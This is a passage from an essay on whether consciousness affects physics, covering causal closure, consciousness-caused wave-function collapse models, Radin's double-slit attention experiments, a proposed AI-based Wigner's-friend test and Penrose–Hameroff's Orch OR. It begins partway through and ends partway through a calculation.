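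Carroll replies that you can't add behaviour to the Core Theory without violating it, and on this point he has the stronger argument. The theory's equation gives the next state of the fields from their present state, with no room for another influence. If particles end up somewhere other than where the equation predicts, the equation is wrong about those particles, whether we call the extra influence an addition or a correction. Goff has in effect accepted that he must choose between the Core Theory and new physics, and has chosen new physics. He also accepts that it would be detectable. If the front of the brain, but not the back, had functions that ordinary electrochemistry couldn't explain, he would take that as strong evidence about where consciousness is located.

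Emily Adlam questions a different part of the inference, the assumption that large things depend on small ones. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, Adlam (2024) argues that the mathematics linking short and long distances in quantum field theory can usually be run in either direction, so it is at least technically possible that large things don't depend on small ones. But reversing the order of dependence would not change how any electron moves unless the equations also changed.

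### Why does injury hurt?

Other critics don't dispute Carroll's evidence or logic, but argue that the second option, in which consciousness changes nothing, is so implausible that we should take new physics seriously. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, relies on an argument that William James published in 1879. Food is pleasant when we are hungry, and burns hurt. If feelings have no effects, natural selection can't explain why they fit our needs so well, because it acts only on what bodies do. An animal would survive just as often if it felt bliss while pulling its paw out of a fire, or if it fled from a tiger while conscious of nothing or only of something irrelevant.

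In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) puts the probability of new laws connected with consciousness at 0.2. He reaches this estimate by weighing the arguments for such laws against those for epiphenomenalism, for the view that consciousness is an illusion, and for the adequacy of current physics. He admits that physics describes living creatures very well and that nobody has seen dramatic anomalies, so any new effects must be subtle.

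James's argument is powerful against epiphenomenalism. But it doesn't apply if pain is itself a brain state that makes an animal withdraw, because natural selection can then favour pain for that effect. Carroll holds a view close to this. Kent rejects that view partly because he accepts Chalmers's argument from the possibility of a world physically identical to ours but without experience. His case for new laws therefore depends on both Chalmers's argument and James's.

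It is also unclear whether new laws would solve the puzzle. If, under a new law, some feeling F made animals withdraw, evolution would attach F to injuries. But the law would work equally well whether F was agony or bliss, so it wouldn't explain why injuries hurt. Joe Henson, replying to an earlier essay of Kent's, argues in *Consciousness in Physics* (2012) that new physics in the brain would only add more physical events to match with good and bad feelings. Kent raised the same difficulty in *Quanta and Qualia* (2016) and said that he had no plausible solution. The fit between pleasure and survival is therefore a good reason to think that feelings affect behavior, but a much weaker reason to expect electrons in the brain to depart from known physics.

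### Why do people find consciousness baffling?

Elitzur starts from a different fact, that people say they are baffled by consciousness and insist that the redness of a rose seems to be more than any process in the brain. If the two are identical, this bafflement is a mistake, and it must have a cause that scientists can find. Elitzur argues that no failure of logic, thinking or neural function could produce this mistake. He concludes that people talk about experience because experience itself affects their brains, although he dislikes the resulting dualism and the damage it does to physics.

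The argument is appealing partly because it makes a prediction. Speech consists of muscle movements, so neuroscientists could in principle trace the words "I can't see how this could be only neurons" back through the brain. Elitzur would be wrong if ordinary electrochemistry accounted for every step, but if some step lacked a sufficient physical cause, he would have found what Carroll asks for.

Until then, his claim that no error could explain the bafflement is the weak point in his argument. A brain that monitored its own activity only in outline might well report simple qualities and find no mechanism behind them, much as we see a solid table without seeing atoms. We don't know whether that would produce exactly our kind of puzzlement, but an unsolved problem in psychology is weak evidence for new physics. Carroll draws the opposite conclusion, that if people would say the same words in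 a purely physical world, the words can't be evidence of anything non-physical.

### Would closure make theories of consciousness untestable?

In *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice* (2021), Johannes Kleiner and Stephan Hartmann call closure "unscientific" because no experiment can distinguish between two theories of consciousness that both accept it. Scientists have to record their results physically, for example as a pattern of magnetised regions on a hard disk. If both theories accept closure, neither changes anything in the physical account of an experiment, from the picture on the screen to the volunteer's brain, the finger on the button and the disk. Both theories therefore imply the same data in every experiment.

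Suppose one theory places experience at the front of the brain and another places it at the back, but they agree about what every neuron does. A volunteer in an experiment would press the "I saw it" button whichever theory was right. To choose between the theories, researchers have to add an assumption, such as that people who report an experience usually have one.

The proof depends on holding the complete physical description fixed. Nobody has that description, and rival theories often disagree about it, for instance about which neurons will be active when a person sees a face. Kleiner and Hartmann accept that an experiment can show that one of the theories is wrong about the neurons. But even with a complete physical description, an experiment couldn't determine which parts of it come with experience. This is a version of the hard problem, and it doesn't show that closure is false, because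 closure could be true and still leave a question that experiments can't answer.

### What a measurement would have to show

Brains are complicated enough to produce surprising scans and unpredictable decisions under ordinary laws, so neither would be evidence against the Core Theory. An anomaly would be evidence against it only if it were larger than the uncertainty in the ordinary prediction. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used their equations for a squid's nerve fibre to calculate that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and they measured 21.2. The difference was not evidence of a new force, because the equations were known to be approximate.

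One possible test uses the channels that let ions into a neuron. Experimenters can already record a single channel as it opens and closes. They could compare one in the cortex of an awake animal with the same type in a cultured cell, at the same voltage, temperature and chemical composition. Recording a million openings would measure the opening rate to about 0.1 per cent. But some channels are so sensitive that their rate can more than double for every 3 millivolts across the membrane, so an unnoticed voltage error of 4 millionths of a volt would produce a false anomaly of 0.1 per cent.

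Atomic and nuclear frequencies would provide a cleaner test because they depend less on the state of the cell. If a particle's mass or charge depends on consciousness, magnetic resonance signals from the relevant tissue should shift when an animal loses consciousness and shift back when it wakes. Anaesthetics also change blood flow, temperature and chemistry, so experimenters would need to see the same shift with several unrelated drugs and in natural sleep, and no shift when they gave the same drugs to a brain slice in a dish.

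## Whether consciousness collapses the wave function

Since the Schrödinger equation doesn't cover collapse, anyone who wants consciousness to act on matter without breaking a tested equation will naturally look there.

### Von Neumann's chain and Wigner's friend

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann described measurement as a chain. To find the temperature of some water, you can read a thermometer. You can also treat the mercury as part of the system you are studying and calculate how light travels from it to your eye, then continue through the retina and into the brain. Von Neumann held that at some point you have to stop and say that the observer perceives the result.

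He showed that the stopping point makes no difference to the predicted results. Suppose a particle has an amplitude of 0.6 for slit 1 and 0.8 for slit 2. If collapse happens at the detector, the detector shows 1 with probability 0.6² = 0.36, and the observer sees what it shows. If nothing collapses before the observer, the joint state is

0.6 (slit 1, detector 1, brain 1) + 0.8 (slit 2, detector 2, brain 2)

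Collapse at this later stage also gives result 1 with probability 0.36. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to recombine the detector's two alternatives and look for interference. Decoherence makes this infeasible in practice for an ordinary detector.

Von Neumann never clearly stated that consciousness causes collapse. Chalmers and McQueen, in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), think his remarks suggest he was neutral, since he called the boundary between observer and observed largely arbitrary. Fritz London and Edmond Bauer went further in 1939, writing that the observer's consciousness plays an essential role because an observer can look inward and know "I see a 1". Most readers have taken this to mean that consciousness causes collapse, although the philosopher Steven French reads them differently.

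Eugene Wigner published the best-known argument that consciousness collapses the wave function in 1961. A friend in a closed laboratory watches for a flash, which a particle will cause if it is in one state but not if it is in another. The particle is in a superposition of both. If the Schrödinger equation applies to everything in the laboratory, Wigner must describe his friend as in a superposition of having seen a flash and having seen none. He then asks, and the friend reports having seen a flash before the question. Wigner thought it absurd that his friend had been in "a state of suspended animation" until he asked. He concluded that the equation must fail for conscious beings.

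The friend's answer is weaker evidence than it seems. A friend who definitely saw a flash would say "I had already seen it", and one who definitely saw nothing would say "I already knew there was none". Because quantum evolution is linear, a friend in superposition gives one of these answers in each branch. The friend would therefore say the same thing if the detector had caused the collapse, or if no collapse had happened.

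Wigner gave up the idea by the late 1970s. He worried that it led towards solipsism, since each person could treat everybody else as being in a superposition until they spoke. He was also impressed by a 1970 paper in which the physicist Dieter Zeh argued that large objects are never isolated from their surroundings. Wigner concluded that the Schrödinger equation, which applies to isolated systems, doesn't describe large objects, so an unconscious instrument could complete a measurement. But decoherence, the effect of those surroundings on a quantum system, doesn't produce a single result by itself, and Wigner later proposed an extra term in the equation for large bodies.

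### The usual objections

The physicist John Bell asked in 1990 whether the wave function of the universe could collapse only once a single-celled creature had appeared, or only once someone had a PhD. He was objecting that if consciousness causes collapse, none could have happened before conscious life existed, and that the idea doesn't specify which organisms qualify.

One objection concerns events that happened before minds existed. Three billion years ago, a uranium atom in a zircon crystal decayed and left a trail of damage that a geologist can see today. If only minds cause collapse, the crystal stayed in a superposition of damaged and undamaged states until minds appeared. This is strange but consistent with what we observe, because everyone who examines the crystal finds a definite trail that looks three billion years old. Chalmers and McQueen add that many cosmologists already accept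 large superpositions in the early universe.

The other objection is that "conscious" is too vague a word for a law of physics. The philosopher David Albert fairly objected in 1992 that Wigner's proposal makes no definite predictions unless someone specifies exactly which systems are conscious. Chalmers and McQueen reply that a precise theory of consciousness would supply the definition, and that different theories would make different predictions about which systems cause collapse.

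Many worlds, pilot waves and objective collapse all do without consciousness, and people also raise this as an objection. It can't refute the idea, because by the same reasoning we could reject any interpretation simply because others exist.

Chalmers and McQueen's best point is that the usual objections to conscious collapse and to dualism, the view that the mind is something over and above the physical, don't work against someone who accepts both. Physicists often reject conscious collapse because it seems dualist, and philosophers often reject dualism because it violates causal closure, the principle that physical events have only physical causes. But if a nonphysical consciousness causes collapse, closure is false. Sean Carroll's case for closure doesn't rule this out, because it sets aside the randomness of quantum measurement. A materialist can also accept conscious collapse, by identifying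 consciousness with a complex physical property that triggers collapse.

### A mind that could never wake up

Chalmers and McQueen, who are both more sympathetic to many worlds, tried to build the best version of the theory. Their central idea is that consciousness resists superposition. When a superposition spreading along von Neumann's chain reaches the brain states that correspond to experience, it would put the person into a superposition of two experiences. At that point the whole chain collapses together, including the measured particle.

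In the simplest version, experiences can never be superposed at all, even for an instant. This version fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement stops a system from changing. Imagine a sleeper whose state, if left alone, would turn smoothly from "asleep" to "awake":

state = cos θ (asleep) + sin θ (awake), with θ rising from 0° to 90°

A single check at the end finds the person awake with certainty. Now make N equally spaced checks. Before the first, θ has risen by only 90°/N, so the check finds "asleep" with probability cos²(90°/N). The collapse then resets θ to zero and the process starts again. The probability that every check finds the person asleep is

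P = [cos²(90°/N)]^N

The probability of not waking up is 0.78 with 10 checks, 0.98 with 100, and 0.998 with 1,000. Checking twice as often doubles the number of opportunities to wake up but cuts the probability at each one to about a quarter, so the total probability of waking up roughly halves.

The effect is real. In 1990 Wayne Itano and colleagues exposed about 5,000 beryllium ions to a radio pulse that would normally move nearly all of them from one state to another. When they checked the ions twice during the pulse, only half ended up in the new state. With 64 checks, hardly any did.

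A property that can never be superposed behaves as if it were continuously measured, so P equals 1 and the sleeper would never wake up. For the same reason, a universe that began without consciousness could never have become conscious.

Broka (2019), in *Consciousness and the Problem of Quantum Measurment*, tries to save the strict version. The calculation above assumes that "asleep" and "awake" are quantum states with zero overlap. Broka drops this assumption and allows two almost identical physical states to correspond to different experiences. A brain could then go from seeing blue to seeing green in a tiny step, without passing through a forbidden mixture. This avoids the Zeno problem, but only because Broka doesn't specify which physical states go with which experiences. He can place the boundaries wherever he needs them, so it is hard to see what observation could count against the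 theory.

### Gradual collapse

Chalmers and McQueen's own solution lets experiences enter superpositions but makes those superpositions unstable. They borrow the mechanism from the physicist Philip Pearle, who compared collapse to a gambling game. One player starts with $60 and the other with $40, and they bet a dollar on each coin toss until one has everything. The first player wins 60 per cent of these games. Similarly, the probabilities of two alternatives can start at 0.6 and 0.4 and drift randomly until one reaches 1, and the long-run results match the Born rule.

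In Pearle's theory, collapse is faster when the alternatives place more mass in different positions, and in Chalmers and McQueen's, it is faster when the experiences differ more. A sleeper can therefore pass through a brief superposition of "asleep" and "awake". The Zeno problem returns if collapse is too fast, but if it is too slow, people would spend long periods in superpositions of very different experiences.

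This version also allows a first mind to emerge. The universe could have gone billions of years without a collapse, until some small part of its wave function contained a conscious creature. Nearly every collapse would then have returned the universe to an unconscious state, but with enough chances, one would eventually have produced a conscious state.

Chalmers and McQueen measure how much two experiences differ using integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. The theory assigns a system a number, Φ, for how much the whole constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts do separately. It also assigns each conscious state a mathematical structure that is supposed to capture what the experience is like. Chalmers and McQueen don't endorse the theory, which has limited experimental support, but it is precise enough to calculate with.

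Wigner brought in consciousness because he found a superposition of experiences absurd, but the repaired model requires such superpositions, perhaps all the time. Chalmers and McQueen consider this a significant drawback. They suggest that we wouldn't notice the superpositions because they would usually be very short or involve nearly identical experiences. A person in a superposition of seeing a ball on the left and on the right would not report double vision, since each alternative leads to an ordinary report of one ball. This explains why nobody reports such states, but not what it would be like to be in one.

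The model also gives consciousness a smaller role than many of its supporters would want. If collapse always follows the Born rule, consciousness settles which result occurs but can't make any result more likely. An unconscious being whose brain states caused collapse directly would behave the same way and would be just as likely to say "I am conscious". Chalmers and McQueen accept most of this, but answer that in the actual world consciousness would still be the cause. They mention a stronger version in which conscious choices bias the odds towards intelligent behaviour, but they don't find it attractive. That version would be an example of Carroll's second form of new physics, in which the mind changes the probabilities.

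Roger Penrose reverses the order of cause and effect, holding that collapse produces consciousness.

### How many rules does it take?

Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, developed a simpler variant from an early version of Chalmers and McQueen's work. Only the amount of integrated information, Φ, resists superposition. Since Φ is a physical quantity, this needs no non-physical mind. As collapse proceeds towards one alternative, the probability of the other shrinks relative to it by a factor of roughly

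e^(−2λt(Φ₁ − Φ₂)²)

where t is the time and λ sets the overall speed. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are equal, the exponent is zero and neither alternative ever wins.

Someone who looks at a screen in a superposition of showing green and showing blue enters a superposition of seeing each color. In this model, that superposition collapses only if the two experiences differ in integrated information (Φ), and there is no obvious reason why seeing green should involve more of it than seeing blue. Okon and Sebastián reply that the two results quickly have different effects on the surroundings and so on the person, which makes exactly equal Φ extremely unlikely. But the collapse rate depends on the square of the difference in Φ, so a tiny difference would produce a very slow collapse.

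Chalmers and McQueen avoid ties by using the whole structure of an experience. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller, 2026) works this out for about the smallest system that counts as conscious under the theory. The system has two units that swap states at every step. Each unit is on or off, so the system has four possible states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. All four have the same Φ but, in the version of the theory that Chalmers and McQueen used, different experiences. The difference between 00 and 11 is twice that between 00 and 01, and so is the difference between 01 and 10.

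The simplest collapse law would give each state one number and make superpositions collapse at a rate proportional to the square of the difference between the states' numbers. McQueen and colleagues proved that this can't work. If we place the four states on a line, 01 and 10 must be equally far from 00, so they lie on opposite sides of it. State 11 must also be equally far from 01 and 10, so it lies halfway between them, where 00 is. Superpositions of 00 and 11, which should collapse fastest, would then never collapse.

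With two numbers for each state, the four can sit at the corners of a square and the problem disappears. Larger systems need far more numbers. Chalmers and McQueen's own formula for the number of separate collapse terms in a system of n units is

2^(2n+1) × (2ⁿ − 1)

This gives 96 terms for two units and more than two billion for ten. A newer version of integrated information theory doesn't help much, since one of its standard examples has only five units but more than 13,000 relations for a collapse law to track. McQueen and colleagues expect similar trouble for any theory in which an experience depends on both the brain's wiring and which neurons are active. A law of nature could be that complicated, but conscious collapse originally appealed to people because it seemed to complete quantum mechanics with one simple rule.

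### Testing the models with a quantum computer

A quantum computer stores information in units that can be superposed, so it is well suited to testing whether consciousness collapses the wave function. An experimenter would prepare a system in a superposition of two states that a theory links to different experiences, keep it isolated, and check for interference. If the interference survives, either the theory of consciousness is wrong or such experiences don't cause rapid collapse.

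Researchers came close to such a test in 2016 with a device that swaps two quantum bits or leaves them alone, depending on the state of a third. When the researchers put the third bit into a superposition, the device behaved as quantum mechanics predicts. But the two bits didn't feed back into each other, so their Φ was probably zero.

McQueen and colleagues describe a circuit with the necessary feedback. Two photons travel through optical cables that cross and loop back, so that each place receives the polarisation that was at the other. Setting one photon to "horizontal" and the other to a superposition of "horizontal" and "vertical" produces the required state. It is debatable whether this system has any integrated information (Φ). If its units are the two places, each affects the other, but if they are the photons, each carries its own polarisation round the loop and Φ is zero. In the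 newest version of the theory, all four states of the two-unit system also count as the same experience, so superposing them would not test whether consciousness causes collapse.

Chalmers and McQueen expect quantum computers to keep working and think it would be foolhardy to bet against them. Working quantum computers would rule out rapid collapse in very simple systems. Supporters could reply that consciousness requires a higher Φ, that collapse is slower, or that integrated information theory is wrong. Each reply keeps the general idea but drops a specific prediction. The idea would gain support only if someone found a system that stopped showing interference when its supposed consciousness crossed a threshold stated in advance.

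### Asking people to influence a laser

The parapsychologist Dean Radin has tried to detect an effect of the mind directly. For *Consciousness and the double-slit interference pattern*, Radin, Michel and colleagues (2012) at the Institute of Noetic Sciences in California shone a laser through two slits, each 10 micrometres wide, inside a sealed black box, and recorded the interference bands with a camera. In the first experiment, volunteers sat about two metres away in a steel-walled room while a computer voice told them to "influence the beam" or to relax. Each session had 40 of these periods, lasting 15 to 30 seconds each. If attention to the slits acted like a measurement, the bands should have weakened slightly during the periods of attention.

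The team ran six experiments with 137 people over 250 sessions. They found the predicted weakening, with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁶. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect and the statistical assumptions are correct. Another 250 sessions with nobody present gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.67. People who meditated produced a larger effect than those who didn't.

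The physicist Fotini Pallikari, in *Did Attention Really Collapse the Photon Wavefunction?*, finds inconsistencies in the published details of the apparatus and signs of a shift in the spectrum computed from the bands. It is easy to confirm that something is wrong with the details. The spacing of the bands should equal the wavelength times the distance from the slits to the camera, divided by the distance between the slits:

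(632.8 nanometres × 10.4 centimetres) / 200 micrometres ≈ 329 micrometres

The camera's pixels were 7 micrometres wide, so the bands should have been about 47 pixels apart, but Radin and colleagues report about 69. The discrepancy could come from a misprint in one of the distances, and it doesn't explain why the bands would vary with a volunteer's attention. But the claimed effect is so small that readers need to know exactly what the apparatus was doing.

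Jan Walleczek and Nikolaus von Stillfried published a more serious challenge in 2019. They commissioned Radin to run a new test of 10,000 trials, blind and with the predictions fixed in advance. The predicted effect didn't appear. One set of 1,250 sham trials, with nobody present, did produce an apparent effect (p = 0.021). About one comparison in fifty will do that by chance, so it is only modest evidence of a fault in the method and matters less than the failure to find the original effect.

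Even a reliable effect would not be good evidence for Wigner's theory. The volunteers couldn't see the slits, and they received no information from the box about which slit a photon used. There is reason to expect a change only if people can gain information about a sealed box by imagining it, or affect the box in some other way. Neither von Neumann nor Wigner proposed anything like this.

### A failed prediction and a tiny p-value

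Radin later ran a larger test with preregistered hypotheses, which he filed before collecting the data. For *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference* (Radin, 2025), he sent custom-made devices to 47 people around the world who had experience in focusing their attention. Each participant watched a signal based on the light in one part of an interference pattern, while the device recorded another part that nobody saw. The combined data supported none of the three preregistered hypotheses.

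Radin then looked for other patterns and found that, while people were watching, interference declined progressively in the observed part compared with the unobserved part (p = 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). The same analysis gave p = 0.77 when nobody was watching.

Searching through data after a prediction has failed is a reasonable way to find new ideas, but it makes p-values hard to interpret. If a researcher tries 20 independent analyses on pure noise, the chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 is

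1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

Luck of this kind can't plausibly explain Radin's p-value, since even a million attempts would have only about a 6 × 10⁻⁸ probability of producing one that small. A faulty assumption in the calculation is more likely. His p-value corresponds to a difference of about 7.5 standard errors, where the standard error is the expected size of chance variation in the result. Light readings taken close together often resemble one another. If 25 successive readings contained only as much information as one independent reading, but the analysis treated them as 25 independent readings, the true standard error would be five times larger than calculated. The difference would then be 1.5 standard errors, with an unremarkable p-value of about 0.13.

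Nobody has shown that this happened in Radin's experiment, and the normal result without observers counts against a simple drift in the laser. But other things may have changed between the two kinds of period, and Radin himself discusses environmental influences. A tiny p-value can be evidence against chance under a particular set of assumptions, but it can't establish that attention caused the result.

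Testing this requires preregistering the decline as the main prediction, specifying the analysis completely, and collecting new data, preferably in someone else's laboratory. Older data can't provide this test. For example, Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2021) first reported an experiment from 2012 and 2013 in *Psychophysical Interactions with a Double-slit Interference Pattern*, and rightly called its evidence exploratory.

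In 2026 the institute reported a preregistered test in which human and AI observers viewed recordings after they were made. According to *Does the Mind Shape Reality?* (Aroa, 2026), the team split a very stable laser beam into separate spots and recorded the brightness of two of them, to test whether a recording that nobody has seen stays undecided until someone looks at it. Aroa presents the experiment as a sign that human consciousness may be involved in collapse, and that its influence may reach backwards in time.

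But conscious collapse, as von Neumann and Wigner understood it, predicts no difference in the recordings. By von Neumann's calculation, each brightness has the same probability whether collapse happens at the sensor or in the mind of a person who opens the file a month later. The probability is also the same if an AI opens the file or if nobody does. If human viewing changed the average brightness, the Born rule would be wrong. That would be a far more surprising discovery than conscious collapse, and laboratories with no stake in the result would need to confirm it.

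### Wigner's friend as a computer program

Putting an observer into a superposition and looking for interference would test Wigner's argument directly. Physicists have done this with very simple "observers". In 2019 a group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh used six photons, some of which acted as the friends. If every friend's result were a single fact for everyone, and distant choices couldn't affect it, a certain combination of correlations could not exceed 2. The group measured about 2.42. In 2020 a team led from Griffith University in Australia broke a similar limit that follows from weaker assumptions. Both results agree with quantum mechanics, but few people think a photon observes anything in the sense that worried Wigner.

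Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel have proposed using an AI that runs entirely on a quantum computer, a plan that Musser (2022) describes in *Schrödinger’s A.I. Could Test the Foundations of Reality*. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Two laboratories share many pairs of entangled particles. In at least one of them, the AI measures its particle and forms a thought about the result.
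2. An experimenter outside chooses at random what to do next. One option is to ask the AI what it saw.
3. The other option is to run the AI's whole computation backwards, which erases its memory of the result, and then measure the particle in a different way.
4. After many runs, the experimenters compare the results from the two laboratories.

If quantum mechanics applies to the AI, the reversal works and the correlations exceed the limit. If the AI's thought collapses the superposition, running the program backwards can't restore it, and the correlations stay within the limit. Scientific American's *This Twist on Schrödinger's Cat Paradox Has Major Implications for Quantum Theory* notes that most interpretations predict the same results for such tests, while collapse theories predict different ones.

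Ordinary computer chips constantly give off heat, and any of that heat can carry away information about what the chips are doing. So the AI would need to run on a quantum computer with very good error correction, far larger than any that exists.

If the experimenters built one and the correlations exceeded the limit, the result would refute the idea that the AI's kind of thinking causes rapid collapse. Someone who believes that only living brains are conscious could accept the result and still agree with Wigner. The experiment can't settle whether the AI is conscious, because the AI would give the same reports either way.

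If the correlations stayed within the limit, the first explanation to check would be noise, since a single stray photon can destroy interference. The experimenters could test this by running a program of the same size and length that performed a meaningless calculation. If that program could be reversed and the AI couldn't, repeatedly and on different machines, they would have strong evidence for new physics. They would still have to find out which feature of the AI's computation was responsible, and that feature might have nothing to do with experience.

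## Penrose and Hameroff's theory of consciousness from gravitational collapse

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, think that collapse causes consciousness. They call their theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. "Reduction" is another word for collapse, and "objective" means that it happens without an observer. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) set out the theory in a long review. It combines several claims, any of which could be true if the others were false:

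- Mathematical understanding involves something that no computer could do.
- The brain must therefore use a physical process that no computer could simulate, and collapse is the only serious candidate.
- Gravity causes collapse, after a time that depends on how much mass is in two places at once.
- Every collapse comes with a flicker of experience.
- Microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons, organise these collapses into conscious thought and influence when neurons fire.

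### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

Let F be a set of axioms and rules for proving statements about whole numbers, precise enough for a computer to follow. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write a statement in arithmetic, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F proved G(F), it would also prove that G(F) is provable in F, which contradicts G(F). So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), which means G(F) is true.

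The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and Penrose, in books published in 1989 and 1994, argued from this that no program is a complete model of a human mathematician's mind. Suppose someone claims that F captures everything a certain mathematician can prove. She can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true, but F can't prove it, so F doesn't capture everything she can do. The same argument applies to any other program.

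The standard objection is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", and F can prove that too. To conclude that G(F) itself is true, which F can't prove, a mathematician has to know that F is consistent. It is easy to believe that a few textbook axioms are consistent, but a program that captured all of her reasoning might be far too long for anyone to check. Logicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms he published in 1893, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

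Penrose replies that individual mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can recognise and correct them. He is concerned with the methods they trust after the most careful checking. A mathematician who doubted that those methods were sound would have no reason to rely on them. He also devised a version of the argument in which nobody has to inspect the program:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F captures everything I can establish.
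2. I trust my own methods, so on this supposition F proves only truths.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On the same supposition F′ also proves only truths, so G(F′) is true.
4. I have just derived G(F′) from "I am F". F′ should contain everything I can derive from that, but it can't prove G(F′).
5. So I am not F.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers finds this version much more interesting than the older one, but he traces the contradiction to the second step. Suppose a reasoner, computer or not, is certain that it will never establish a falsehood, and it considers the sentence "I will never establish this sentence". Establishing the sentence would make it false, so the reasoner concludes that it will never establish it, and thereby does establish it. Certainty about one's own soundness leads to the contradiction without any assumption about computers, so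 the contradiction can't show that we aren't computers.

Koellner (2018) found in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that the argument also needs ideas of truth and provability that apply to sentences about truth and provability. Without careful rules, such ideas produce paradoxes like "this sentence is false". Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Penrose. He thought his theorems implied that either no machine can match the mind or some mathematical questions are beyond any possible proof. Koellner derived Gödel's conclusion in a formal system built for the purpose.

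*Provability of Consistency* (2026) questions whether Gödel's theorem stops a machine from proving its own consistency. The theorem prevents ordinary arithmetic from proving one particular sentence that expresses its consistency. But arithmetic can verify a procedure that takes any derivation and proves that it doesn't end in a contradiction. Whether that amounts to proving consistency is debatable, since a mathematician who trusts arithmetic also believes the sentence it can't prove. Most logicians reject the Lucas–Penrose argument, but John Burgess, quoted in *Orchestrated objective reduction*, points out that they disagree about exactly where it goes wrong.

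AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026, which is good evidence that finding a deep proof doesn't require a non-computable process. These results don't settle Penrose's argument, because he claims that a computer can't understand why its rules are sound. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) similarly distinguishes a machine's certificate from a person's understanding of why a theorem is true.

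### From mathematics to physics

If Penrose were right about mathematicians, their brains would have to do something no computer could simulate. The Schrödinger equation doesn't provide this, because a computer can approximate its solutions as closely as we like, given enough time and memory. Textbook collapse adds only randomness, and a computer can be given random numbers. Penrose therefore needs collapse to follow a further rule that is neither computable nor random.

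Hameroff and Penrose suggest that collapse in the brain may select particular states through such a rule, but they don't say what the rule is. They add that when a superposition becomes entangled with its surroundings, the randomness of the surroundings completely hides the effect. This explains why collapse in a laboratory looks random. But if the rule changes the odds of each result inside neurons, it is an example of the new physics Sean Carroll asked to see, in which the Born rule fails in brains. It is also unclear how selecting one arrangement of proteins over another would help a mathematician recognise that G(F) is true.

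A physicist can reject all of this and still believe that gravity causes collapse, because Penrose has a separate argument for that.

### Why gravity might cause collapse

According to Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves space and time. If a heavy object is in a superposition of two positions, there should also be a superposition of two slightly different curvatures. The Schrödinger equation needs one time for the whole superposition, but Penrose argues that there is no exact way to match moments in one curved geometry with moments in the other. He treats the mismatch as an uncertainty E in the energy of the superposition. Unstable systems with an energy uncertainty E, such as some radioactive nuclei, last for about ħ/E on average, so he proposes the same lifetime for the superposition:

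τ ≈ ħ/E

For a rigid object, E is the energy needed to pull it away from an identical copy of itself, starting with the two in the same place and working only against their gravity. In general,

E = (G/2) ∬ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

where G is the gravitational constant and δρ is the density of matter in one alternative minus its density in the other. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had reached the same expression by another route in the 1980s.

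Gravity is so weak that the formula gives very long lifetimes for superpositions of small objects. A single electron might stay in a superposition for thousands of years or more. A 10-kilogram cat in a superposition of alive and dead would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Objects between these extremes should collapse in measurable times.

Hameroff and Penrose add that each collapse is a moment of "proto-conscious" experience, even in a rock, where the experience has no meaning or content. They treat such experience as a basic feature of the world, perhaps like mass and charge. Their view is close to the panpsychism that Philip Goff defends. The theory doesn't explain why a collapse should feel like anything, so it leaves the hard problem unsolved.

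### How many proteins does a thought need?

Microtubules are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, made of many copies of a protein called tubulin. They give cells their shape and serve as tracks for carrying materials. In the 1980s, Hameroff proposed that tubulins process information by switching between states in response to their neighbours. In Orch OR, tubulins can be in superpositions of these states. Signals from other neurons set up the superposition, it develops according to the Schrödinger equation, and gravity ends it. The states that remain then affect whether the neuron fires. "Orchestrated" refers to this organisation, which also has to keep the superposition isolated until τ has passed.

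Hameroff and Penrose estimated how many tubulins this would take. They chose τ = 25 milliseconds, because electrical rhythms of about 40 cycles per second often accompany conscious perception. They assumed that each carbon nucleus in a tubulin is in two places 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart, which is also the radius they used for the nucleus. With m for its mass and a for its radius:

energy needed: ħ / 0.025 s ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules

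energy per nucleus: Gm²/a ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ joules

nuclei needed: about 4 × 10¹⁴

A single carbon nucleus would take about 300,000 years to collapse. A tubulin has the mass of roughly 9,000 carbon atoms, so the total is about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose give 2 × 10¹⁰, which is close enough for an estimate this rough. They estimate that a neuron contains 10⁹ tubulins and suppose that 0.1 per cent of them, or a million, take part. The superposition would then extend over 20,000 neurons, in line with common estimates of how many neurons are involved in a conscious perception.

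The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends heavily on how sharply located the nuclei are. Even a nucleus that isn't in two places has some spread in its position, and Penrose's own rule is to use that spread when calculating E. In a germanium crystal at the temperature of liquid nitrogen it is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, according to Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*. That is 2,000 times the shift that Hameroff and Penrose assume. Two blurred nuclei so close together overlap almost completely, so their densities hardly differ. If R is the spread and d the much smaller shift, the energy per nucleus is roughly

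E ≈ Gm²d²/R³

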